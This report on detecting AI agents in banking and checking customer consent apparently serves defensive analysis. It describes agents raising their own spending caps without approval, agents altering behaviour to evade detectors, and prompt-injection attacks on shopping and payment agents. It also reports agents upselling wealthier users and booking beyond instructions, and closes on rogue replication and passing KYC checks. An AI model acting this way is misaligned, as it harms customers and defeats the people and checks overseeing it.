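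That suggests that most agents identify themselves in some way. But Arkose Labs, a competitor, states in its report for the third quarter of 2026 that personal AI agents identify themselves less than 3 percent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026).

Some of the gap could come from agents that Oscilar missed, because agents that don't identify themselves are much harder to count. Oscilar's figures work out to about 168,800 sessions with an identifying header or signature and 29,800 without. If Oscilar detected only one in ten of the sessions without either, the true number would be about 298,000, or 64 percent of the total instead of 15 percent. But to match Arkose's figure, Oscilar would have to have missed more than 99 percent of them. The two companies are probably counting different things. Arkose's figure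 covers only personal agents, and Oscilar may count a header that identifies the software even if its developer never meant it as a declaration.

BioCatch and Oscilar also differ on where agents appear. According to The Paypers' *BioCatch launches AiRE to detect AI agents*, close to half of the agent interactions BioCatch detected were at account opening, compared with 7 percent of sessions for Oscilar. This may be partly because BioCatch works mainly for banks, while Oscilar's count includes business software, where people rarely apply for an account. A few fraudsters each submitting thousands of applications could also raise BioCatch's share, even if few ordinary customers use agents.

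Agent traffic rose 450 percent between January and December 2025, according to *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026), a report by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which screens online transactions for fraud. The traffic was mostly card payments and logins to gaming and gambling sites, with no sign of malicious intent. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) then reported growth of more than 750 percent in the first half of 2026, and added that most personal agents do not identify themselves as agents. If the two figures belong to one series, traffic multiplied by 5.5 and then by at least 8.5, or about 47 times in 18 months. Agents could still account for a very small share of all traffic, because the growth rates come without a starting number. Some of the growth may also come from better detection.

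All these companies sell detection, so they gain when banks worry about hidden agents. Regardless of who publishes it, a count of detected agents, like Schwab's count of blocked attempts, cannot show how many went undetected.

Plaid says its new tool found 2.3 times as many agent sessions as competing products in side-by-side tests on live traffic, with no increase in false positives, according to The Paypers' *Plaid launches Agent Detection for AI agents*. If Plaid is right about the extra sessions, the competing products found at most about 43 percent (1 ÷ 2.3) of the agent sessions, and a smaller share if Plaid's tool also missed some.

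Surveys of bankers are even less useful here. In a BioCatch survey of 1,440 banking leaders, 80 percent said their institution had already encountered attacks using AI agents. Yet BioCatch also says most banks lack the tools to recognise most agent activity as it happens. Some banks may have worked out afterwards that an agent was responsible, but others are probably guessing.

A bank could learn more by having employees use a hundred different agents in their own accounts, without telling the fraud team which sessions to look for, and counting how many the team finds. The result would hold only for the kinds of agent the employees tried, but the bank would know how many of those agents it had missed.

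### What controlled tests have found

Researchers can count misses because they know in advance who is behind each session. Wang and colleagues built a website on which agents and students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each of the seven agents made 1,000 visits, and the students supplied 546. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, and tested it on a fifth of the visits. They scored it with F1, a measure that falls both when the classifier misses members of a category and when it wrongly adds others, and that reaches 1 when it makes no mistakes. The classifier had to name the agent as well as tell it from a person:

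- With the browser and device fingerprint alone, it scored 0.82.
- With behaviour alone, it scored 0.999.
- With both, it scored 1.

The classifier scored lower on unfamiliar tasks. When it was trained on two of the three tasks and tested on the third, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, and between 0.93 and 0.97 when the fingerprint was added.

A bank can't count on the higher range. The researchers ran the locally installed agents on a few of their own machines, while the students used their personal computers, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise the researchers' machines. That wouldn't help when an agent runs on the customer's computer, so the results for behaviour alone are a better guide. They may understate how well a classifier can tell agents from people, because F1 also falls when the classifier mistakes one agent for another, which might not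 matter to a bank.

The classifier also needed about a minute for its accuracy to level off with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. Agents typically finished a task within three minutes. A bank that relies on behaviour might therefore do better to decide just before it releases a payment than at login.

In Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), *Whose Agent Are You?*, a classifier identified six agent systems with 100 percent accuracy on another test site and separated them from people and conventional crawlers. It combined the timing of requests, the encryption messages, the headers and behaviour on the page. The network evidence was more useful early in a visit, but after three requests the classifier scored only a little over 0.6.

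A detector can also fail because its designers gave it no category for AI agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to separate people from ordinary bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude controlled a browser. Three of the detectors classified 30 to 39 percent of the agent sessions as human. The fourth caught them all, but relied on features that the researchers considered brittle. When the researchers retrained detectors with "agent" as a third category, the detectors found every agent. A bank whose bot detection is a few years old may have a detector trained only on people and ordinary bots.

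That perfect result comes from a narrow test. Every agent used Playwright, and the detectors mainly recognised how that tool produces clicks and pointer movements. The researchers had expected the pauses while the AI model decides what to do next to be important, but the detectors worked just as well without them. The human sessions came from people solving visual puzzles with a mouse, so none of them typed or scrolled. Detection held up when the researchers removed the typing and scrolling measurements, so the result didn't depend on that difference, but the test doesn't show how the detectors would classify someone who never uses a mouse.

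A bank may know that a session is automated without knowing whose software is running it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 14 AI models was controlling a browser, with an F1 of up to 0.96. But it did little better than chance when the same models ran in different agent software, and it was poor at recognising that a model was new to it. A bank would therefore need new training examples whenever a developer released a new agent, and perhaps after a major update. Criminals could also use the technique on a malicious website to identify a visiting model and choose an attack known to work on it.

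In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) tried to distinguish AI agents from simpler bots as well as from people. They recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by 12 people, six bots and three agent set-ups, and their classifiers averaged 95.8 percent accuracy on tasks left out of training. A bank should probably expect accuracy closer to this than to 100 percent, although 12 people can represent very few of the ways bank customers behave.

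Existing products may do much worse. When Wang and colleagues tested the same seven agents against Cloudflare's free bot controls, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which was on its list of registered bots and had probably identified itself. The other six completed their tasks. Paid products should do better. Socure, an identity verification company, claims 99.99 percent accuracy in identifying named agents such as Muse, according to Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026), but that figure comes from laboratory tests of agents that Socure already knew.

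### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

A detector can catch every agent by flagging every session. Choudhary and colleagues found that a detector using one particular measurement flagged all the agents, but also all the people and bots. A bank therefore also needs to know a detector's false positive rate, the share of human sessions it wrongly flags as agents.

Even a low rate can produce many mistakes when agents are rare. Suppose a bank has one million sessions, of which 1 percent are agents. Its detector finds 90 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the people:

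- Agents: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000
- Agents correctly flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- People: 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000
- People wrongly flagged: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

More than half of the 18,900 flags are wrong, and the detector still misses 1,000 agents. The results change a great deal with the false positive rate and with how common agents are:

| Agents' share of sessions | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
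|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 9,000 | 990 | 90 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 900 | 999 | 47 percent |

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent makes the flags much more reliable, but if agents are also ten times rarer, about half of the flags are wrong again. No bank has published the share of its sessions that are automated. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that agents were still a tiny percentage of the total in HUMAN Security's data in 2025. Usage has grown fast since then, and as agents become more common, a larger share of the same detector's flags will be correct.

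The academic studies are too small to show that a detector has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on about 109 human visits, and it made no mistakes. As a rule of thumb, if no errors occur in *n* trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is 3 ÷ 109, or 2.8 percent, which would mean about 27,000 wrong flags in the bank's million sessions. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the researchers would need about 3,000 human visits without an error, preferably from 3,000 different people. One model tested by Choudhary and colleagues classed about 1.5 percent of people as ordinary bots.

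Banks have enough sessions to measure this, and small differences add up at their scale. Feedzai, another fraud detection company, claims its technology leads to 6,000 fewer unnecessary security checks per million logins than competing products, according to The Paypers' *Feedzai expands Digital Trust for AI agent detection*. The figure covers all such checks, not just those meant for agents, but it is the same order of magnitude as the difference between 9,900 wrong flags and 990.

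How much a wrong flag matters depends on what the bank does next. If the bank asks 9,900 people to confirm a payment on their phones, most will lose a few seconds. If it locks them out, some will miss a rent payment, and the bank will get thousands of angry calls. If half of a detector's flags are wrong, it can still be good enough for requesting confirmation, but not for locking accounts. Socure's product returns a confidence score instead of a yes or no, so a bank can set a different threshold for each action.

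### Agents that imitate people

Detection also gets harder when developers change their agents. In October 2026, Fullstory gave its customers a way to detect Muse. Within days, around 16 October, the number of Muse sessions it found dropped sharply. Fullstory believes Muse changed its behaviour to avoid detection. Meta could have made the change for another reason, but a bank using that detector would have missed Muse sessions either way. Fullstory says it rebuilt the detector within hours, using sessions it had already recorded, and no longer publishes its methods.

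AI agents already differ in how closely their behaviour resembles a person's. In Fullstory's *A Tale of Three Agents*, Muse moved the pointer in curves and clicked slightly off centre. Anthropic's Claude Duet and a start-up's agent, Instinct, clicked the exact centre of each button, and only Duet identified itself. A detector that looked for exact clicks would therefore catch Instinct but not Muse.

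Criminals have more reason to imitate people than Meta does. LexisNexis reports that malicious bots can now move a cursor around a login screen convincingly enough to get past the latest behavioural detectors. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built to imitate people passed most of the checks the researchers tried, although the timing between its actions still differed from a person's.

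Imitation also increases false positives. As agents look more like people, a bank that wants to keep detecting 90 percent of them has to flag sessions that are less unusual, and more of those sessions will be human. The bank can avoid this only by finding new signals, which developers may also learn to imitate.

Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work* calls this kind of inference "perishable" and expects that standards for agents to declare themselves will replace most of it. It reports that Meta and Sierra released version 1.0 of their Poppy protocol on 13 November, and that Muse now looks for it first on every site it visits. If other large developers follow, banks will have fewer honest agents to detect, and criminals' agents will make up a larger share of those that still hide.

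### Who pays for the mistakes

False positives will fall more heavily on customers who use assistive technology. Someone who uses a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, often moves between headings and buttons with the keyboard, so the bank sees clicks with no pointer movement before them. Someone who dictates can enter a whole sentence at once, much as an agent does when it pastes text. Password managers, which any customer might use, fill in login forms instantly. Some agents also read pages through the accessibility tree, a description of the page's buttons and labels that browsers provide for assistive technology.

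The average false positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose that 1 percent of the bank's 990,000 human sessions involve assistive technology, and that the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of these but only 0.1 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, because none of the studies above measured how often detectors flag people who use assistive technology:

- With assistive technology: 9,900 × 0.10 = 990 wrong flags
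- Without it: 980,100 × 0.001 = 980 wrong flags

The overall error rate is only 0.2 percent, but half of the errors fall on 1 percent of the sessions. They will probably affect the same people repeatedly, because those people use the same equipment every time. The academic tests used students and puzzle solvers, so they would not have revealed this pattern. A bank could check for it by testing its detector with disabled customers before using it to block anyone. It could also let these customers register their equipment, but they would then have to disclose a disability to be treated like everyone else.

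The check that lets a customer clear a wrong flag can also be a barrier. A blind customer cannot solve a visual puzzle, and someone who types slowly may struggle to enter a confirmation code before it expires. A correct flag can do as much harm as a wrong one if a disabled customer is using an agent because she cannot use the website without it.

A bank has to watch people to find the agents among them, which reduces everybody's privacy. BioCatch's system collects more than 3,000 data points, including keystrokes, mouse movements and touches on the screen. In November 2025, the company said it was analysing 16.1 billion sessions a month and protecting 555 million people (BioCatch, 2025).

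The Paypers describes BioCatch's data as anonymised. BioCatch (2026) uses the more cautious word "pseudonymized" for its device recognition product, meaning that a code replaces the customer's name. It says the product collects no names, addresses or social security numbers. But the product recognises a device across websites and apps, and can alert one bank that criminals have used the device at another. This is useful against fraud, and it works because the data remain linked to a particular device, and usually to its owner.

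Behaviour can identify people even without a name. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people by Crichton and colleagues, in which users lost 78 to 85 percent of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session. A bank already knows who its customers are, so the greater risk is that it uses behavioural data for purposes other than identification. For example, a change in someone's typing might suggest an injury or illness that a lender could be tempted to consider.

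Banks may not need to collect so much. Choudhary and colleagues found every agent in their tests using only two measurements, how often the pointer moved and how much the length of clicks varied. With five, they separated people, bots and agents almost perfectly. But a developer can imitate two measurements more easily than 3,000. Keeping old recordings involves a similar trade-off, since Fullstory could rebuild its Muse detector so quickly only because it had recorded what every visitor did, including the people. A bank could reasonably collect detailed behaviour on the pages where customers add payees and send money, delete it after a few weeks, and collect much less when someone is only checking a balance.

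### Which agents a bank can find

A bank can identify a declared agent by checking its signed requests, so it doesn't need behavioural detection for that. Behavioural detection is still useful for noticing when software takes over a session that the customer started, or when a declared agent starts behaving unusually for that agent.

Detection works best on undeclared agents, particularly those that run on a large provider's servers, because the bank can collect examples of each popular agent and honest developers have some reason not to spend time evading banks. Detection is much less dependable when the agent runs on the customer's own machine. A bank that bans undeclared agents can therefore expect to catch many of the remote ones but miss an unknown number of the others.

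A criminal's agent is easy to find if the criminal uses ordinary software and takes no precautions. A careful criminal will make the agent imitate a person, so the bank may do better to look for signs of theft that don't depend on whether a person or software is typing, such as a new device, a new payee and an unusually large payment. Arkose says its product can tell a malicious agent from a customer's, but gives no error rate. In BioCatch's survey, 72 percent of banking leaders expected it to be very difficult to tell legitimate AI activity from malicious activity, according to Biometric Update's *Digital trust under threat from advanced fraud, AI agents*.

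With an unsupervised agent, a bank may be able to tell that software is in control, but not that nobody is watching it. If a person never takes over and the agent works at all hours for months, its owner may have died, lost interest or never existed. The record would look the same if the owner had set the agent up carefully and trusted it to pay the electricity bill.

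## Whether a bank can tell what the customer approved

A bank can know which agent is acting without knowing whether the customer approved the action. Suppose that Muse signs its requests, a registry lists its key, and the customer has confirmed that she uses it. If Muse then requests a $400 payment to a furniture shop, the bank can tell that the request came from Muse, but the customer may have asked it only to compare prices.

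A bank often lacks the evidence to tell what a customer approved. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a panel discussion at a banking conference in November, reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The panel also heard that a shopping task can give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires.

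### General instructions, mandates and single payments

Customers can approve an agent's payments in more or less detail, which changes how much the bank can check:

- *A general instruction*, such as "keep my bills paid", leaves the agent to decide what counts as a bill, whether the amount is right and when to pay. The bank usually never sees the instruction, and could not compare a payment with it if it did.
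- *A bounded mandate* sets limits that the bank can check each payment against, but the bank can't check anything the customer left out.
- *Approval of one payment* covers, for example, $140 to one account today. The bank can check every detail except whether the customer understood what she was approving.

A general instruction can lead an agent to do something the customer didn't approve, even without fraud. Ilan Zerbib, founder of the start-up Sapiom, asked his agent to help find a nice hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission, according to Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents*. FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, has warned them about agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", according to Fortune (2026).

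A mandate would have stopped the hotel booking if it had left out hotels or set a low enough limit. But an agent can stay within a mandate and still do something the customer doesn't want. Suppose she lets her agent pay five companies up to $600 a month in total. In March it pays $220 for electricity, phone and water. Then her home insurer, which is also on the list, sends a renewal notice for $370. The agent pays it the same day, bringing the total to $590.

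The payment passed every check, but the customer had found another insurer that charged $290 and was about to switch. Nobody deceived the agent, and it broke no rule. A separate limit on payments to the insurer might have helped, but she would have had to foresee the problem when she signed the mandate.

An agent has even more room to disappoint the customer when it shops for her. Wagner and Mushahwar imagine a consumer who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have chosen. Sometimes the agent also spends more than it should. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco gave 13 AI models identical requests from fictional users with different finances. Eight of the models systematically chose more expensive options for the wealthier users, with average differences of up to $198 for flights, according to Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information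 to upsell wealthier individuals*. A bank couldn't detect this with a spending cap set high enough for any reasonable flight.

Better records help with some disputes. Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Such records could show whether Zerbib had allowed his agent to book or only to search. They would help less in the insurance example, where the customer doesn't dispute that the agent did what the mandate allowed.

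### What Barr proposed

Michael Barr said in a November speech that banks could not verify agents or customers' consent. He also argued that agent services would last only if they came with controls. According to Infobae, he was speaking for himself rather than for the Federal Reserve Board.

He asked for strict authentication, explicit verification of consent for each action, and technical limits. Authentication would establish which agent is acting, and verifying consent would establish that agent's authority to act. The limits would reduce the damage if either check failed. He also wanted rules that make agents respect norms and values, though a bank has no obvious way to test whether an outside agent does.

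His proposal on consent can be read in two ways. BTC-ECHO, a German cryptocurrency news site, takes it to mean that the customer should agree to every transaction, in which case she would have to approve the insurance renewal herself and could refuse it. But a bank could also verify consent by checking each action against a mandate she has already signed. It would then find a valid mandate for the renewal and pay.

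### Tying an approval to one payment

For most online payments, EU law already ties the customer's approval to the amount and the payee. Under the EU's technical standards on customer authentication, which have applied since 2019, the bank must make the customer aware of both, and the approval produces an authentication code that becomes invalid if either changes.

Suppose a customer approves a €140 payment to her electricity company. Her phone could calculate an approval code from the amount, the company's account number and a secret key that it shares with the bank. If an agent submitted the same code with a payment of €1,400, the bank's calculation would give a different result, and the bank would refuse the payment. An ordinary six-digit login code isn't tied to a payment's details, so anyone who has it can use it for anything the session allows.

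This protects the customer from anyone who changes a payment after she approves it, and from a thief who has only her password. It doesn't protect her if she approves the account number on a forged bill. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer a check that compares the payee's name with the name on the account. That should expose many forged bills, but not one from a fraudster who has opened an account in a similar name.

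The rules also allow some automation. A bank may waive the full procedure for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, such as a fixed subscription, once the customer has approved the series. An electricity bill that changes every month doesn't qualify, but the exception for trusted payees could cover it.

### When an agent can raise its own limit

An approval protects the customer only if her agent can't give it for her. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, tested this with wallets from Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC. A wallet's owner can cap her agent's spending, and Circle emails her for approval before the cap goes up. In the tests, the agent could read its owner's email, as many personal agents can.

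The researchers asked each of ten AI models to pay three one-cent invoices, and repeated the test 20 times per model. The daily cap was also one cent, so the agent could not pay all three that day without a higher cap. Nobody told the agents to change the cap or attacked them, but nine of the ten models raised it without the owner's approval in at least one run.

A model counted as breaking the limit if it did so even once in 20 runs, so this doesn't mean that agents broke it nine times out of ten. The rates varied widely, and more capable models did not consistently have lower rates. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never raised the cap. It paid as much as the cap allowed and told the owner which invoices remained. An agent that has always respected its limit might therefore break it after the owner switches to another model.

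When the researchers added a malicious email encouraging the agents to raise the cap, the number of models that did so fell to seven, because some recognised the attack and became more careful. In another test, the researchers asked the agents only to summarise the inbox, while an attacker posing as the owner sent emails. Five models, mostly Qwen and DeepSeek, raised the cap and paid the attacker at least once. The GPT and Claude models largely resisted. Circle has since warned users not to give an agent access to the inbox that receives approval codes.

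According to BTC-ECHO, Barr said some models treat safeguards as obstacles rather than rules. The agents' behavior in the invoice test fits that description, although they may have been trying to help, since their owner had asked them to pay every invoice.

Circle's servers enforced the cap throughout, so the weakness was in who could change it. A bank can have the same problem. A daily transfer limit of $500 gives little protection if an agent can log in with the customer's password and raise it to $5,000. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is weaker still, because only the agent enforces it. For a limit to be effective, the bank has to check every payment against it and accept changes only through a channel the agent can't access.

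Breckenridge and colleagues prove the stronger claim that no approval procedure can be secure if all communication between the customer and the bank goes through a machine the agent controls. The agent can read whatever the customer would read and send whatever she would send, so the bank can't tell her answer from the agent's. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the agent controls the machine even while she is setting up her approvals.

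A separate device can solve the problem, but it has to prove to the bank that it created its own secret key. Otherwise the agent could pretend to be the device. The researchers found that common authenticator apps and hardware wallets fall short. They also built a working system on ordinary iPhones and Android phones, in which the customer approves each action with a button or her fingerprint. A bank's own phone app could probably do the same. Text messages offer less protection, particularly if they also appear on the computer the agent is using.

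### Why asking every time can backfire

Even a secure approval doesn't show that the customer read the request. Breckenridge and colleagues set aside whether people approve requests without thinking, but doing so may be the biggest weakness of human approval. In September 2022, an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor ignored the requests at first but eventually accepted one, which let the intruder in.

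A bank could therefore catch fewer bad payments by asking for approval often than by asking occasionally. Suppose an agent makes 300 payments a year, three of them bad, and the bank asks the customer to approve all 300. Her attention soon slips, and she reads only 20 percent of the requests. If she notices every bad payment she reads about, she stops 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 bad payments a year on average.

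If the bank asks only about new payees and large sums, she gets 20 requests, including two of the three bad payments, and reads 80 percent of them. She then stops 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bad payments a year on average. These figures are invented, and the result would reverse if she read every request carefully. A bank could measure how carefully its customers read by occasionally sending a harmless test request that they should refuse.

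Approving every payment also takes away some of the convenience the customer wanted. The agent can still find each bill, compare it with last month's and prepare the payment, so a customer with eight household bills a month has to tap eight times. Many people would accept that, since only 24 percent of consumers in PYMNTS's research were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. But approving each payment is impractical when an agent buys data in hundreds of tiny payments a day, and it doesn't suit a customer who wants her bills paid while she is in hospital.

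### How often attackers succeed

The chance that an attacker can take over an agent matters most when no person checks the payment. Three 2026 studies measured this in different settings:

| Study | What the attacker wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | A shopping agent that harms its user, a seller or the shop | Success in 42 to 69 percent of runs, depending on the agent and model |
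| Breckenridge and colleagues | A payment from an agent that is summarising email | At least one success in 20 runs for five of ten models |
| Uchibeke | A transfer to a forbidden recipient from a simulated bank's agent | Success in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2 percent |

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest attack success rates. It tested hostile text placed where a reviewer or seller could put it in an online shop. The tests used two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates may be too high for the best current agents. The rates also cover harms such as distorted reviews and leaked personal details, as well as bad payments. Attacks on the user succeeded about half the time, usually without disrupting the task she had set, so she might get the product she asked for and not notice the attack.

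*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the lowest rate, from replaying 4,371 attacks against 14 models. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool. Contestants talked to the bank's agent directly instead of hiding text for it to find, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the others. Half of the successes came from two of the 790 contest sessions, so the average understates what a skilled attacker can do.

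Uchibeke also repeated the attacks with a separate program that checked each transfer against a list of permitted recipients and other limits. None of the 69,297 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient, while 25,370 payments still went through. Uchibeke's company develops such checks, but the result is plausible because a program that compares two account numbers has no judgement for an attacker to manipulate.

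The same experiment shows that a list of permitted recipients can't establish whether a payment is legitimate. In one set-up, 809 of 1,293 contest prompts led all 14 models to request a payment to the one permitted recipient, and the payments went through. The rules allowed those payments if they had the right documentation, and Uchibeke doesn't judge whether they were legitimate. A bank that checks only the account number and the amount can't judge that either.

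Sellers can also take advantage of an agent when the money goes to a permitted payee. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models passed 79 of the tasks, but nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79 percent of these cases. A payee list would let both through if the customer had approved the seller, and a spending cap would only limit the loss.

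Limiting how much each agent can spend, or whom it can pay, greatly reduces what a fraudster can steal, even at the lowest of these success rates. Suppose a fraudster reaches 100,000 customers' agents and succeeds with 0.2 percent of them, or 200. If each agent can empty an account holding $5,000, the fraudster gets $1 million. If each can spend only $150, he gets at most $30,000. If each can pay only the customer's electricity company, he gets nothing unless he controls that company's account.

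### What transaction monitoring can catch

A bank can notice a suspicious payment without knowing whether a person or an agent ordered it. A first payment to an unfamiliar account is a good warning sign, because a thief usually needs to send the money somewhere new. An unusual amount is another. If a customer's electricity bill has been between $120 and $180 all year, a payment of $1,400 is probably a mistake, even though the payee is correct.

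Speed is harder to interpret. Twenty transfers in a minute would be alarming from a person, but an agent might make them because its user asked it to settle up with everyone after a holiday. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection, warns that automated agents can now carry out familiar payment attacks at machine speed, which defenders cannot yet measure. A bank can add up payments over an hour and a day, and pause them when the total gets too high.

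Monitoring is tuned to human habits, so Chargebacks911, which sells software for payment disputes, expects more false alarms as more agents shop (The Paypers, *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*). A bank can reduce them by keeping a separate history for each declared agent. If an agent has paid the same five companies in the first week of every month, a payment to a sixth at midnight on the 20th is worth checking. This doesn't work for an agent that uses the customer's password, because its payments are mixed with the customer's own.

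Monitoring compares a payment with what the customer has done before, not with what she wants now. It would probably miss the $370 insurance renewal, especially if she had paid the same insurer a similar sum a year earlier. It could also stop a payment she wanted to make, such as the deposit on a new flat, because she had never paid anyone that much.

### Comparing the controls

Each control prevents different losses:

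| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Any payment or change of settings by the agent | The agent can leak or misuse what it reads |
| List of permitted payees | Payments to a thief's account | Unwanted, repeated or excessive payments to a permitted payee |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | Any loss below it |
| Delay | Losses that somebody notices in time | Losses nobody notices, and late payment of urgent bills |
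| Human approval | Payments the customer recognises as wrong | Payments she approves by habit or because of a forged bill |

Read-only access offers the most protection against theft, but an agent that can read a large bank balance may still spend more of its user's money elsewhere. The study of wealthier users found that blocking an agent's access to financial information was the only measure that largely closed the gap in prices. A customer who wants cheap flights might therefore do better not to connect her bank account to the agent that books them.

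For regular bills, a payee list and a cap for each payee work well together, as they did in the $150 electricity mandate. The customer loses very little automation, because the agent rarely needs to pay anyone else. Both controls work only if the bank stops the agent from editing them.

Shopping needs a different arrangement, because the customer can't list every seller in advance. OnePay, a US financial app, offers "spend pockets" that cap what an agent can do, according to Newcomer. If a pocket holds $200, a bad purchase can cost no more than that. Browserbase, which supplies browsers for agents, is building controls that let an agent browse a website but not buy anything. Either control would have spared Zerbib most of the cost of his hotel.

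Human approval is most useful for payments that these limits don't cover, such as those to a new payee or for an unusually large sum. Requiring it for all outgoing money, as Bank of America wants to, is safer for customers who read every request but may be less safe for those who don't. Customers should give approval through a device the agent can't control, and the request should show the amount and the payee in words they can understand.

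A delay can also keep payments automatic if the bank tells the customer about each payment when the delay begins. Suppose the bank holds any payment above $200 made by an agent for a day and messages her that it will go out tomorrow unless she objects. She doesn't need to do anything about the payments she wants. If she reads the message about the $370 insurance renewal, she can cancel the payment and switch to the insurer that charges $290.

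## Whether identity checks can exclude an AI system that no person answers for

A bank that delays a payment and messages the customer relies on someone reading the message. If the customer is an unsupervised AI agent, there may be nobody to read it, especially if someone released the agent deliberately or it escaped the control of the company that built it. Such an agent would probably still need money, and banks open accounts only for people and organisations they can identify. Identity checks meant to stop money laundering might therefore also help to contain it.

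### The safety argument

METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, treats money as a basic need for a system that spreads without human help. Its definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation", in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), includes making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and using it to get more computing power. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that any AI agent needs resources, whatever its goal, and cannot run without computing power.

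Suppose a runaway AI system earns money by translating documents under an invented name. Its clients want to pay into a bank account, and the company that rents it computers wants a card number. A bank supplies these only to a customer it has identified, and an AI system can't be that customer. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that an AI system has no legal standing of its own and can act only under the identity of a person or an organisation. The system could do without an account, but that would limit its growth. It could invent a person, but the bank might notice. Or it could find a real person to help, but that person might report it, and investigators could question them. The identity check might therefore cut off the system's money or reveal that the system exists.

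Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest in *IDs for AI Systems* that governments could have financial institutions request an ID from any AI system that makes a large transaction. The ID would refer to one running copy of the system and could link to its past incidents and any other copies it had created. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe *identity binding* in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which means verifying a person or company and then linking them to an agent. They point out that KYC rules already allow a bank to attribute an agent's actions to the customer whose account it uses.

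Both papers are mainly about holding someone accountable for scams and accidents, but the same records would help find a runaway system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies KYC to the sellers of computing power. To control who can train the most advanced models, it would make large cloud companies identify any customer who uses more than a set amount. Running a copy of a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a runaway system could stay below a threshold set for training.

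METR doubts that money would be much of an obstacle. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, METR's analysis of "rogue replication" found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying to the point where they had the computing resources of thousands or millions of human workers. They could pay for this through crime, such as business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or manager and gets a company to send money to the wrong account. METR estimates that agents with 5 percent of this market would take hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also thinks they could get computing power without a legal identity and hide it well enough to make shutting them down impractical.

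This is a good argument against relying on identity checks alone. But the checks still matter in METR's example, because companies usually pay these fraudsters by bank transfer. The fraudsters therefore need accounts to receive the money, and each account is in somebody's name.

Identity checks matter much less for a system that never has to pay for anything. Robert Wiblin of the non-profit group 80,000 Hours, discussing a May 2026 report by METR, considers why a model might start a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company. Such a deployment would run on the company's own computers. A system could also break into other people's machines, or use a self-custodied wallet to receive and make payments.

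An Australian government paper, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), lists rogue replication among the dangers of open networks, where no central authority can make agents carry an identity or shut them all down. Banking does have such authorities, so it is one of the few places where a government could enforce an identity requirement, though a runaway system might also do things that don't involve banks.

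### What models could do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built the RepliBench benchmark to track whether models could copy themselves across the internet. Its 20 evaluations cover the main steps: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing the KYC checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

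*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review from August 2025, lists passing identity checks among the main remaining gaps in models' ability to replicate, along with setting up copies that last and getting past realistic security. It warns that models could overcome these barriers within a few generations.

On 11 of the 20 evaluations, success rates rose from less than 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models by summer 2025. The top models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and staying in place. Their success at obtaining money and computing power can be consistent with the review, because this involves several tasks. A model could do well at most of them while still failing identity checks, and the overall score doesn't show whether that happened.

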